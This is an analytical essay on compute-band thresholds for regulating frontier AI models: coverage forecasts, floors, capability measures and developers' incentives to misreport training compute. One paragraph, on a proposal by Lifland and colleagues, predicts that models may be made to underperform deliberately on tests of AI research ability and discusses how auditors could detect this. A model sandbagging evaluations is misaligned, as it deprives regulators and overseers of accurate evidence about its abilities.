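| k | Line before A's new run | Covered | Line after | Covered | Forecast, new models a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 × 10^26 | A, B | 3.8 × 10^26 | A | 6–8 |
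| 1 | 6 × 10^25 | A, B, C | 1.2 × 10^26 | A, B | 14–16 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D, E | 3.8 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D | 20–24 |

The width of the band is easier to judge in time than in orders of magnitude. At Epoch AI's projected growth rate, a model that equals the leader's when it is finished stays within a band of k = 1 for about eighteen months and a band of k = 0.5 for about nine.

The band is narrower than this for new models, because a developer that trains later has better methods. Compute and algorithms together give a 28-fold gain each year, so a company can match today what the leader could do a year ago with about 1/28 of the compute in today's reference run, far below the line at k = 1. At these rough rates, k = 1 covers new models that trail the leader's abilities by up to about eight months, k = 0.5 by about four, and k = 1.5 by about a year.

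A drafter can use this to work backwards from the models the law should cover. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the best cyber capabilities of any model with downloadable weights. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. If Z.ai trains about as efficiently as the leaders, a band of k = 0.5 would exclude such a model and k = 1 would narrowly cover it.

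### How many models the band would cover

Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast is the most detailed attempt to count the models in such a band. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if, for example, researchers cite it heavily, many people use it or it cost over $1 million to train. Of the roughly 450 entries with a compute figure, they fitted the forecast to the 296 from 2017 to 2023. They left out 2024 because new releases take some months to appear in the database.

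They project that the amount of computation the world uses for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and they assign 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within one order of magnitude of the largest. They assume that each year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

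The median result is 14 to 16 new models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, though the 90% ranges for individual years are as wide as 7 to 35. A fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover a median of 81 models by the end of 2028, with a range of 45 to 148.

The figure of 81 is a running total, whereas 14 to 16 is the number of new models each year. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives about 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and 34 in 2028. The band would bring in about as many new models as the fixed threshold in 2026 and fewer than half as many in 2028. The reduction also depends on dropping old models from coverage. If every model that entered the band stayed covered for life, the yearly medians would add up to about 60 models over the four years, not very far below 81.

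The forecast is flat from 2025 to 2028 largely because Kumar and Manning draw the largest run's share of the year's training compute from the same range each year. In their worked case, about 56 models fit within an order of magnitude of the largest run if it takes 5% of that compute, and only about 5 do if it takes half. Total compute cancels out, so growth alone does not change the count.

If that share fell, more models would fall within the band. This happens in Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2024, where they set the largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25, smaller than Gemini Ultra's the year before. Their median count of models within one order of magnitude of the largest run was 31 for that year, about twice the usual figure. A regulator that hires for fifteen models a year could be badly short of staff if the leading developers paused while everyone else caught up.

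Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it on past years. The database has 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within one order of magnitude for 2020 to 2023, and all four counts fall inside the method's 90% ranges. The median estimates were less accurate, at 12, 9, 9 and 9. Kumar and Manning had also used those four years to fit the method, so the check is a weak test of how well it will predict new years. The database also leaves out models that companies never announce, so a rule that included internal models would cover more models than these counts include.

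Epoch AI published a forecast a month later, using the same database. It expects the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to rise faster, reaching about 80 by the start of 2028, compared with Kumar and Manning's median of 47. But it expects fewer models near the frontier than they do. Since 2010, the median year has had 3 models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Epoch AI's central projection for 2030 is 11, and its more extreme scenarios range from 3 to 56. One reason for the gap may be that Epoch AI fitted its trend from 2010, when far fewer developers were training large models, while Kumar and Manning started in 2017.

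Actual counts are harder to find. Epoch AI's list of 33 models runs to mid-2025 and has only two above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year was seven. With Grok-3 as the reference and k = 1, six of the listed models with estimates fall inside the band, including one that was still in training. Eight others have no estimate, so the true number could be as high as fourteen. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that both forecasts for that threshold may prove too high.

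The reference run has also grown much less steadily than projected. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26, barely more than Grok-3 had used nineteen months earlier. If the largest run had grown steadily at 4.6-fold a year, it would have become more than ten times larger over that period. Companies may well have trained bigger models without disclosing it, but a line based on the public figures would have jumped in February 2025 and then hardly moved.

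### Whether a dangerous model should leave

C's exit illustrates the objection that a model stays just as dangerous when larger ones appear. Suppose testers had found that C's model could guide a person with little training through making a pathogen. While the model was in the band, the law required C to protect the weights from theft and to report incidents. Those duties end when A finishes a larger run, but a thief who stole C's weights the next day would get the same help. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

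Defenders of the rule can reply that expert scrutiny is scarce and should go where regulators will learn the most. A regulator that can thoroughly examine fifteen models a year will probably learn more from A's new model than from a second look at C's.

A little evidence also supports Heim and Koessler's suggestion that society may learn to cope with older models. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. But that comparison covers only individuals over a few months, so it is weak evidence about attacks on companies or governments and no evidence about pathogens.

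The scarcity argument is more useful for deciding which model to examine next than for deciding when a developer's duties should end. It depends on someone having already examined C's model and found the risk acceptable, which the formula doesn't require. C leaves the band when A finishes, even if the tests of C's model are half done or have gone badly.

A drafter can add the missing condition by letting a model leave the law's coverage only when the line has moved past it and an evaluation has found none of a listed set of dangerous abilities. This borrows from the relative definition in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which narrowed the law's scope as evidence of safety built up. C would then stay covered until its model passed the evaluation, and would have a good reason to get the tests done.

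This works only for models that the rule has already covered. If a sixth developer, F, trains a new model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP one month after A's run, that model starts below the line and never enters the band. Because methods have improved in that month, it may even be slightly more capable than C's model, which the rule still covers.

### Adding a floor

A floor treats C and F alike. It is a fixed amount of compute above which the law covers a model however far the frontier has moved on, so the line becomes the smaller of two numbers:

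line = min(reference run × 10^(−k), floor)

A floor, as used here, keeps the line from rising too high. The fixed figure in the AI Diffusion Framework instead kept it from falling too low, because the framework took the *larger* of its two numbers. The table compares a floor of 5 × 10^25 with the two earlier rules, using k = 1 for all three.

| Rule | Line before A's new run | Covered | Line after | Covered |
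|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 6 × 10^25 | A, B, C | 1.2 × 10^26 | A, B |
| Second-largest developer | 3 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D | 3 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D |
| Largest run with a floor | 5 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D | 5 × 10^25 | A, B, C, D |

D is exactly on the floor, so the rule covers it if the text says "at least" and misses it if the text says "more than".

The floor keeps C covered, but it does so by replacing the moving threshold with a fixed one. With k = 1, a floor of 5 × 10^25 takes over once the reference run passes 5 × 10^26, and A's first model was already larger than that. The number of covered models then climbs as it would under any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, and a floor of 5 × 10^25 would cover a number in between. Public estimates put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, so the reference run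 is already near the point where such a floor takes over.

Low fixed thresholds also draw political opposition. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. He argued that it could burden smaller developers and so help the best-funded laboratories. Anthropic's proposal for a 10^25 threshold addresses part of this objection because it applies only to large developers.

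A better answer is to attach different duties to the floor and the band. Above the floor, a developer would have the duties that guard against known dangers and take relatively little work, such as reporting incidents and keeping the weights secure. Inside the band, it would also have to let outside experts look for abilities that nobody has seen before, which takes far more time and skill. After A's new run, A and B would face the full examination, while C and D would only have to keep up their security and reporting. E would have neither set of duties. The number of models above the floor would still grow, but the scarce experts would examine only a few of them.

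Because the floor guards against known abilities, it should fall as algorithms improve. At Ho and colleagues' rate of improvement, an ability that needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP today will need about 8 × 10^24 in a year. A fixed floor will keep covering C's model, but within a year it could miss a new model that is just as dangerous.

### When the largest run is not the best model

So far the example has assumed that more compute means a more capable model. Now suppose that D's methods are thirteen times as efficient as A's. A would then need 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match what D achieves with 5 × 10^25, and D has the most capable model of the five. With A's first model as the reference and k = 1, D is still below the line, so the rule applies to the second-best model but not to the best.

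Something close to this seems to have happened in 2025. Grok 4 was the largest model yet, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates at 6.4 × 10^25. With Grok 4 as the reference run, the line at k = 1 is about 5 × 10^25. If the rule counted only pretraining, GPT-5 could easily have fallen outside the band.

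Heim and Koessler expected this to be uncommon. They cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they doubted that these improvements would let a model leap several generations ahead, and noted that some work better on larger models. They may still be right about models whose training compute differs by a factor of a hundred. But the 2025 cases involve models within about a factor of ten of each other, which is where the line falls when k = 1.

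McCandlish gives a similar example of a fixed threshold failing. According to IT之家, he said that an incident connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. He wants rules to consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run.

The obvious remedy is to measure from the most capable model. That requires a meaningful scale, which SAFE's capability limits would also need, and a way to score every model on it under the same conditions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, is one of the closest things available. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If that model were the reference and the rule covered everything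 within five points of it, the cutoff could be anywhere from 146.5 to 153.4, a range wider than the band itself.

The scale also has to stay the same, or a change in statistical method could bring a model under the rule or remove it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that the organization moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026. Such improvements are normal for a research tool, but a law that used the index would need to name a version and specify how the regulator may replace it.

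Pretraining loss is another candidate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is smooth and, unlike a test score, has no maximum of 100%. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems or write code, so two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. And a regulator could compare two companies' figures only if both had measured them on the same text.

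Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, the amount of compute a model would have needed with older methods to perform as well as it does. In the example, this measure would put D level with A, as it should. But researchers have not agreed on which performance to measure or at what stage, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet.

Until one of these measures is good enough to replace compute, a rule can cover any model that is within the compute band or whose tested capabilities are close to the best. In the example, this covers A, B and C by compute and D by capability. D's coverage would be known only after training, too late for duties that apply during the run, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft. The drafter can narrow that gap by presuming that a developer whose last model qualified on capability will qualify again with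 its next model of similar size.

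## Who gains when the line moves

With k = 1, A's new run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP raises the line from 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, so the rule no longer covers C. A's duties for the new model are the same whatever figure A reports, because the largest run is always inside the band. But A still has reasons to care where the line falls, because the reported figure determines whether the rule covers A's rivals and A's own smaller models.

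### What each developer wants

Each developer would like the line to sit just above its own models, with as many competitors as possible on the other side.

B, whose model took 3 × 10^26, would fall outside the definition only if the reference run passed 3 × 10^27. Until then, B wants much the same as A, because it has to pay for compliance anyway and would rather C paid too.

C wants A to report its compute truthfully, because the true figure would exempt C. C therefore has a reason to tell the regulator if A misreports, though it will rarely know how much compute A used. C can also lower its own figure, by reporting less compute than it used or by making its next model a little smaller.

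D and E were outside the band before A's new run, so they want room to grow. E can train a model almost three times the size of its last one without coming under the rule if the line is at 6 × 10^25, and almost six times the size if the line is at 1.2 × 10^26. E also competes with C for customers, so it would most like the line to be above its own next model and below C's.

### When the leader would misreport

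Suppose A reports 8 × 10^26 instead of the true 1.2 × 10^27. The line is then 8 × 10^25, and C stays subject to the rule. A smaller lie would also work, since any report up to 9 × 10^26 keeps C inside the band. A gains nothing by reporting less than 6 × 10^26, the recorded size of its previous run, because the reference is the largest run to date. A therefore can't lower the line far enough to make D subject to the rule again.

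Now suppose A also sells a smaller model trained with 9 × 10^25, exactly as much as C's. No report can separate the two. The true figure (or anything higher) frees both models, and 8 × 10^26 keeps both covered. Let G be A's gain from C's compliance costs, S what A would save if its own smaller model left the band, q the chance that the regulator catches a false report, and P the penalty. A does better by understating if

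G > S + qP

Suppose C's coverage is worth $12 million a year to A, compliance for the smaller model costs A $5 million, and A expects a 10% chance of a $40 million penalty. Understating then has an expected cost of $9 million, so it pays. If compliance costs $9 million instead, the expected cost is $13 million and A does better by reporting the truth.

A may also want to exaggerate. Suppose its smaller model took 1.5 × 10^26. That model is covered under the true figure, but reporting just above 1.5 × 10^27 would exempt it. No rival has a model between 1.2 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26, so the exaggeration helps no competitor, and A gains if S is greater than qP. A can make the same comparison for any false report, counting only the models between the true line and the reported one. It weighs its savings on its own models in that range against its gains from rivals' models.

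The design of the duties affects both S and G. If the duties apply to the company as a whole, A saves almost nothing when its small model leaves the band, because it must keep its safety framework and staff for the large one. With S close to zero, little apart from the penalty discourages A from understating. Duties that apply to each model, such as a separate approval before release, make S larger. That gives A a reason to report honestly when its small model is the size of C's, but also a reason to exaggerate when the model is somewhat larger. A floor reduces G, because C would keep its security and reporting duties whatever A reported. Only the more demanding examination inside the band would depend on A's figure.

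Measuring from the second-largest developer helps against exaggeration, but it shifts the temptation to understate from A to B. A could claim any figure above 3 × 10^26 without moving the line, because B's run would set it. If B then finishes a run of 7 × 10^26, the line should rise to 7 × 10^25 and release D, whose model took 5 × 10^25. But if B reports only 5 × 10^26, D stays covered.

A could also keep the line down without lying, by stopping its run at 9 × 10^26, a quarter less compute than it planned. At the combined 28-fold annual gain from compute and algorithms used earlier, the resulting model would be about a month behind the one A had planned. A month is a long delay in this industry, and it would affect A's most important product. A false report does A no harm unless someone discovers it, so misreporting is the more likely problem.

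### How C's costs become A's gain

G is smaller than C's compliance bill because A benefits only to the extent that C's burden lets A charge more or win customers, and B takes some of that benefit. The standard account of this strategy is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). The paper compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive others out. Raising a rival's costs requires no such loss and can pay even if the rival stays in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

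Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs rise, it sells less at any given price, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm. The strategy pays if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. If the strategy does not affect demand itself, the condition is

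ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The term ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and ε_s measures how strongly the fringe's supply responds.

If the dominant firm has a 60% market share, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the left-hand side is 0.44 × ΔMC. So if regulation adds $1 to the fringe's cost of serving a customer, the dominant firm can charge about 44 cents more, and it gains if its own cost per customer rises by less than that.

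Under a frontier-relative rule, A pays for its own compliance wherever the line falls. If A has no smaller model near the line, ΔAC is zero and A gains from any price increase. If it has one, the saving it gives up by keeping the line low counts as a cost, which is why the misreporting condition includes S.

The model fits AI only loosely, for two reasons. B is a large competitor with its own pricing strategy, not part of a passive fringe. Also, most of the duties in these laws, such as audits, testing and security, cost about the same however many customers a company serves, so they give C no reason to raise its prices while it stays in the market.

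*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that fixed costs matter when they push a competitor out or stop one from entering. Suppose each firm in a market earns $9 million before fixed costs if there are three firms, and $16 million if there are two. With fixed costs of $6 million, three firms each make a profit of $3 million. If one of them gets a regulation passed that raises everyone's fixed costs to $9 million, a third firm can no longer make a profit. One leaves, and the other two make $7 million each. The firm that pressed for the regulation has more than doubled its profit, although its own costs rose as much as its rivals' did. A would gain even more, the whole difference between $9 million and $16 million, because it pays for compliance in any case.

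Ordinary paperwork will probably not drive C out. The chip time for C's model would have cost about $63 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and a company that can spend that much can also afford an audit. A six-month wait for permission to release the model could drive C out, however. G is therefore likely to be small under a transparency law and could be large under a licensing law.

Fixed costs may have more effect on companies that have not yet reached the line. In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984), a potential entrant weighs its average cost, including fixed costs, before deciding whether to enter. D and E face a similar choice when they consider a model large enough to bring them under the rule.

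Salop and colleagues also examined how firms might compete to obtain a favourable regulation. In one version of their model, the firms that would benefit must outbid those that would lose. Under a frontier-relative formula, A does not have to outbid C. C might be willing to pay more for a high line than A would pay for a low one, but A supplies the figure that the formula uses.

The rule may still be a good one. As Salop and colleagues point out, a regulation can correct a market failure while enriching some producers.

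### Waiting for the snapshot

A can get the same result by timing its run. Suppose the regulator records the reference run on the first day of each quarter. If A finishes its new run on 30 March, the line rises to 1.2 × 10^26 on 1 April and the rule no longer covers C. If A finishes three days later, on 2 April, the line stays at 6 × 10^25 and C remains under the rule for another 91 days, until 1 July.

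The delay can have a much longer effect if the regulator checks each model only once. If C finishes its next model in May with 9 × 10^25, the old line then covers that model permanently.

A delay is worthwhile to A only if it costs less than it gains. If G is $12 million a year, an extra quarter of coverage for C is worth $3 million to A. If A loses $1 million in profit for every day its new model is not on sale, it breaks even at three days. With annual snapshots, A gains the full $12 million and breaks even at twelve days. On these figures, which are invented but not outlandish, A would postpone a release due just before a snapshot date but would not hold a model back for months.

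If the rule measures from finished runs rather than released models, A can leave a run formally open by adding a little more training while its staff already use the model. This costs almost nothing and requires no false statement. If the rule measures from released models, delay is expensive because A gives up sales, unless A had planned to keep the model in-house for some months anyway.

Commercial pressure is strongest when B is about to release a competing model. A few days may then decide which company wins a large customer, and C's compliance costs hardly matter. The pressure is weakest when A has a comfortable lead, which is unfortunately also when A's figure has the most influence on the line.

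If A wants a smaller model of its own to fall below the line, its incentive reverses, and it will hurry to finish its larger model before the snapshot. C may hold back its next model until the line has risen.

Shorter periods reduce what A can gain from a delay. A drafter could also have the regulator choose the snapshot date at random and reveal it only afterwards, so that A could not tell which days to avoid. The new line would still take effect on a fixed day, so developers would know which line applied to them.

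### The ratchet effect

Economists first analysed this kind of holding back in planned economies, where a factory manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled how such a manager weighs a better reward today against harder targets later. The model covers many periods and uses an explicit rule to set future targets based on current performance.

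Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, objected that planners seldom bind themselves to such a rule. In their model, a planner pays a firm a bonus for each unit of output, sees how much it produces, and then sets new terms for a second period. Only the firm knows whether it is productive or unproductive. A productive firm can produce little in the first period to look unproductive and get easier terms in the second.

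In their worked example, producing y units costs a productive firm y²/4 and an unproductive one y²/2, and the planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit. The productive firm earns the most, 1 after costs, by making 2 units. If it copies the unproductive firm and makes 1 unit, it earns 0.75, so concealment costs it 0.25. If the planner is completely fooled and pays the same bonus again, the firm earns 0.5 more in the second period than it would have if the planner had known the truth. A firm that values next period's income at more than half of today's will therefore hide its ability at least some of the time.

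Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar two-period relationship in which the agent can quit after the first period. In their model too, agents of different ability perform alike at the start because the terms may later be revised.

Weitzman's version resembles a formula written into a statute, because everyone knows in advance how today's figure will determine tomorrow's standard. The version by Freixas and colleagues resembles a number that an official can revise after looking at what companies have done. Promising not to use that information would remove the problem for the revisable number but not for the formula, which works only by using the leader's figure.

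When A reports a larger run under a compute band, the standard becomes easier for others, but A's own duties grow no heavier, so this is not a ratchet in the strict sense. A proposal by Lifland and colleagues comes closest to the planners' problem. It would require companies to devote at least, say, 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish. The government would measure the companies' models and adjust these minimums, so a strong result could lead to tighter limits later. Lifland and colleagues predict that some companies might make their models deliberately underperform on tests of AI research ability. They also think auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on such tasks and by using AI to search the company's research for signs of it.

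Competition can weaken the ratchet effect, in which workers on performance pay hold back because they expect their employer to raise requirements or cut pay. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found that in the laboratory the effect was substantial without competition in the labour market and nearly disappeared with it, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. This gives some support to the idea that commercial pressure limits delay, but only by analogy, because the experiment concerned competition in hiring and an AI developer cannot change regulators the way a worker can change employers.

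### Why comparing firms does not fix the leader's incentive

One remedy for the ratchet is to judge each firm by what others do. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed this for regulated monopolies such as utilities. If the price a company may charge depends on the costs of identical companies elsewhere, a company that cuts its own costs keeps the saving. Shleifer showed that each firm then chooses the efficient amount of cost reduction, and he extended the method to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. The business school IESE similarly recommends that companies set employees' targets relative to others' performance rather than the employees' own past results.

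Under a frontier-relative rule, the compute of a small developer such as C doesn't affect the line, so C doesn't have to worry that training a larger model will bring a stricter threshold later. A can move the line because it is set at a tenth of A's own compute.

Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder (2015), in *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices*, examined a yardstick in which the lowest cost in the industry sets the price for everyone. Suppose two water companies both have costs of $100 per unit. If one cuts its cost to $95, the permitted price also falls to $95, so the company keeps none of the saving. A company that lags still has the full incentive to catch up, but the best performer has no reason to improve. If each company's price instead depended on the other's cost, the company that cut its cost to $95 could still charge $100 and keep the $5.

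Dijkstra and colleagues also found that the best-performer yardstick makes collusion easiest. If both companies agree not to cut costs, neither can profit by breaking the agreement, because its permitted price would fall with its cost. They tested four yardsticks in a laboratory experiment with two firms in each market, and this one produced the highest prices. A and B would both benefit from a low line, and some European carmakers have made a similar agreement to hold back emission-cleaning technology.

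A drafter who tried to copy the better yardstick by measuring each developer from the largest run of any *other* developer would weaken A's incentive to report honestly. A's small model would be measured against B's run, which gives a line of 3 × 10^25, so the model would stay covered whatever A reported. The saving S, which had given A a reason to be honest, would no longer depend on its report. C's line would still depend on A's figure, so G would be as large as before.

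The remedy fails here because the firms in these yardstick models are local monopolies that do not compete for customers. A water company in one region loses nothing if the regulator is generous to a company in another. It cares only about its own price, so leaving its own cost out of the calculation is enough to restore its incentive. A, however, competes with C and cares about the line that applies to C. To remove A's influence over that line, the drafter would have to leave out A's run, which is the frontier the line is tied to.

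### Limits on growth reward a high starting figure

A growth limit like the one in the SAFE AI Act creates the opposite temptation, which is to overstate compute. Suppose each company may at most triple its own training compute each year. A's true level is 1.2 × 10^27, so its ceiling next year should be 3.6 × 10^27. If A reports 2 × 10^27, the ceiling becomes 6 × 10^27, five times what it really used. The false figure raises every later ceiling by two thirds as well, so the second year's is 1.8 × 10^28 instead of 1.08 × 10^28.

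| A's reported starting level | Ceiling after one year | Ceiling after two years | True growth allowed in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^27 (true) | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.08 × 10^28 | 3-fold |
| 2 × 10^27 (inflated) | 6 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 | 5-fold |
| 8 × 10^26 (understated) | 2.4 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^27 | 2-fold |

A could also raise its starting level honestly, by training a larger model than it needs before the baseline date. The extra 8 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $560 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. A company that expects the limit to bind for years might think that worth paying. Audits would not catch this, because the figure would be true. The better defence is a baseline date that has already passed when the bill becomes public.

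If the limit starts from the industry's highest level, a developer that exaggerates its own level raises a rival's ceiling as much as its own. It still gains room to grow but no advantage over the rival, so it has less reason to cheat.

The drafter must also decide whether each year's ceiling is based on what a company actually did the year before. If it is, a company that uses less than its full allowance gets a lower ceiling the next year. If A trains with only 2 × 10^27 in a year when it could have used 3.6 × 10^27, its next ceiling is 6 × 10^27 instead of 1.08 × 10^28. This gives a company that would have been willing to slow down a reason to train at the maximum every year. Calculating all later ceilings from a single baseline year avoids this.

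If a law has both a band and a growth limit and uses the same audited figure for both, a developer's incentive to understate that figure can offset its incentive to exaggerate it. A would have to report 8 × 10^26 to keep C under the rule, but that would cut A's own ceiling for next year by a third, to 2.4 × 10^27. Avoiding that cut is probably worth far more to A than imposing compliance costs on C. A may now prefer to exaggerate, so the figure could still be false, but the regulator knows to look for exaggeration.

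### What AI developers have done so far

No rule with a compute band has been in force, so nobody has had the chance to game one. The American export rule tied to open models lapsed before companies had to comply. This section's claims about how A would behave under a band or a growth limit are therefore predictions from theory. In the laboratory experiments described above, people sometimes behaved as predicted, but they were not choosing the size of a training run.

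Fixed thresholds have existed for longer than those tied to the frontier. Kumar and Manning mention that their forecasts would be too high if regulation made companies less willing to release models above a threshold, but they do not estimate the size of this effect.

Some recent events that look like avoidance have better explanations. The largest publicly known training run barely grew between February 2025 and September 2026, but holding back would not have kept any legal line low, because none depended on the leaders' runs. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, but the company has asked for a lower one, which would bring more of its own models under regulation.

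That request can also be read as an attempt to raise rivals' costs, and David Sacks's objection to a 10^25 threshold comes close to this reading. Anthropic expected the change to affect it more than most rivals, and smaller developers would be exempt. Both facts weaken the suspicion, but neither rules it out, because a company can gain from a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals if the rule also keeps a competitor out.

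The clearest sign of avoidance would be an unusual number of models just below a threshold, say between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Public data cannot show such a cluster, because an outside estimate that is off by a factor of two could put a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations anywhere from 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26.

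## Obtaining the reference figure from the companies that hold it

To set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, a regulator has to know how large that run was. It can ask the company, estimate the figure from outside, get records from whoever supplied the chips, or send an auditor. The public usually has only outside estimates, which are often too rough to show which of the five developers the rule covers.

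### Estimating a run from outside

The methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation* show what an outsider needs to know. If the hardware is known, the calculation is

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, typically 30% to 50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI reported using roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s for ImageGPT, an image model it built in 2020. V100s have a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, neither of which OpenAI had stated, and estimated the total at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

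Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows the model's design. For most language models, the formula is

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are pieces of training text, counted again each time the model trains on them. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the developer calculates how to adjust that parameter. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

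If a company reveals neither its hardware nor its model's design, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are known, then reads off the compute a model with those scores would normally need.

Epoch AI grades each estimate by the range it expects to contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows what each grade would mean for A's new run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP if the regulator knew the other developers' figures exactly.

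| Grade | Error | Where the line could fall (k = 1) | Developers whose status is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 4 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^26 | B, C, D |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 | B, C, D, E |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.9 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^27 | All five |

If the reference figure is a speculative-grade estimate, the threshold could end up higher than A's own training run. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. The top grade includes figures that companies report directly, which have little room for error if the company is honest.

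Electricity supply gives another clue, because it limits how many chips a site can run. By Epoch AI's formula for power draw, an Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts once servers and cooling are included, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 73,000 of them. At 40% utilisation and a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip, the site could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A training run there could use less than this if the company uses some of the chips for other work, or more if the run spans several sites.

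Spending is an even weaker guide to the size of a company's training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would buy about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would account for less than 1% of that compute, and the rest could have gone to anything from serving customers to a much larger training run.

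### Anthropic's correction of the public estimates

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said, as McCandlish had, that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN shows how much one such sentence can change an estimate. He had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the counting formula. After Kaplan's disclosure, he considered 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the earlier figure. He had based his original guess partly on Anthropic's prices, so he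 also had to revise his guess about how efficiently its chips run.

Estimates based on test scores are likely to be too high for an efficient developer. The curves come from other companies' models, so if a developer gets better results from the same compute, the estimate counts its efficiency as extra compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's paper that show another difficulty. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Estimates based on these scores would be highest for the last model, even though estimates based on the loss would be about the same for all three.

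The effect of an overestimate on a frontier-relative line depends on whose training run is overestimated. Suppose the world's largest run produced a Claude model, and outsiders estimated that run at 3 × 10^26 when it really took 7.5 × 10^25. The line at k = 1 would be 3 × 10^25 instead of 7.5 × 10^24, and a rival's model trained with 2 × 10^25 would wrongly fall below it. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, the errors would cancel, because the rule depends only on ratios. But the factor probably varies, since companies differ in how efficiently they train and how much they disclose.

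If outsiders wrongly place a follower inside the band, it will produce its records to get out. A leader has no reason to correct an overestimate of its own run, and may prefer to let it stand if the higher threshold exempts its own smaller models. A regulator could therefore safely use outside estimates as a first guess about followers, but not about the reference run.

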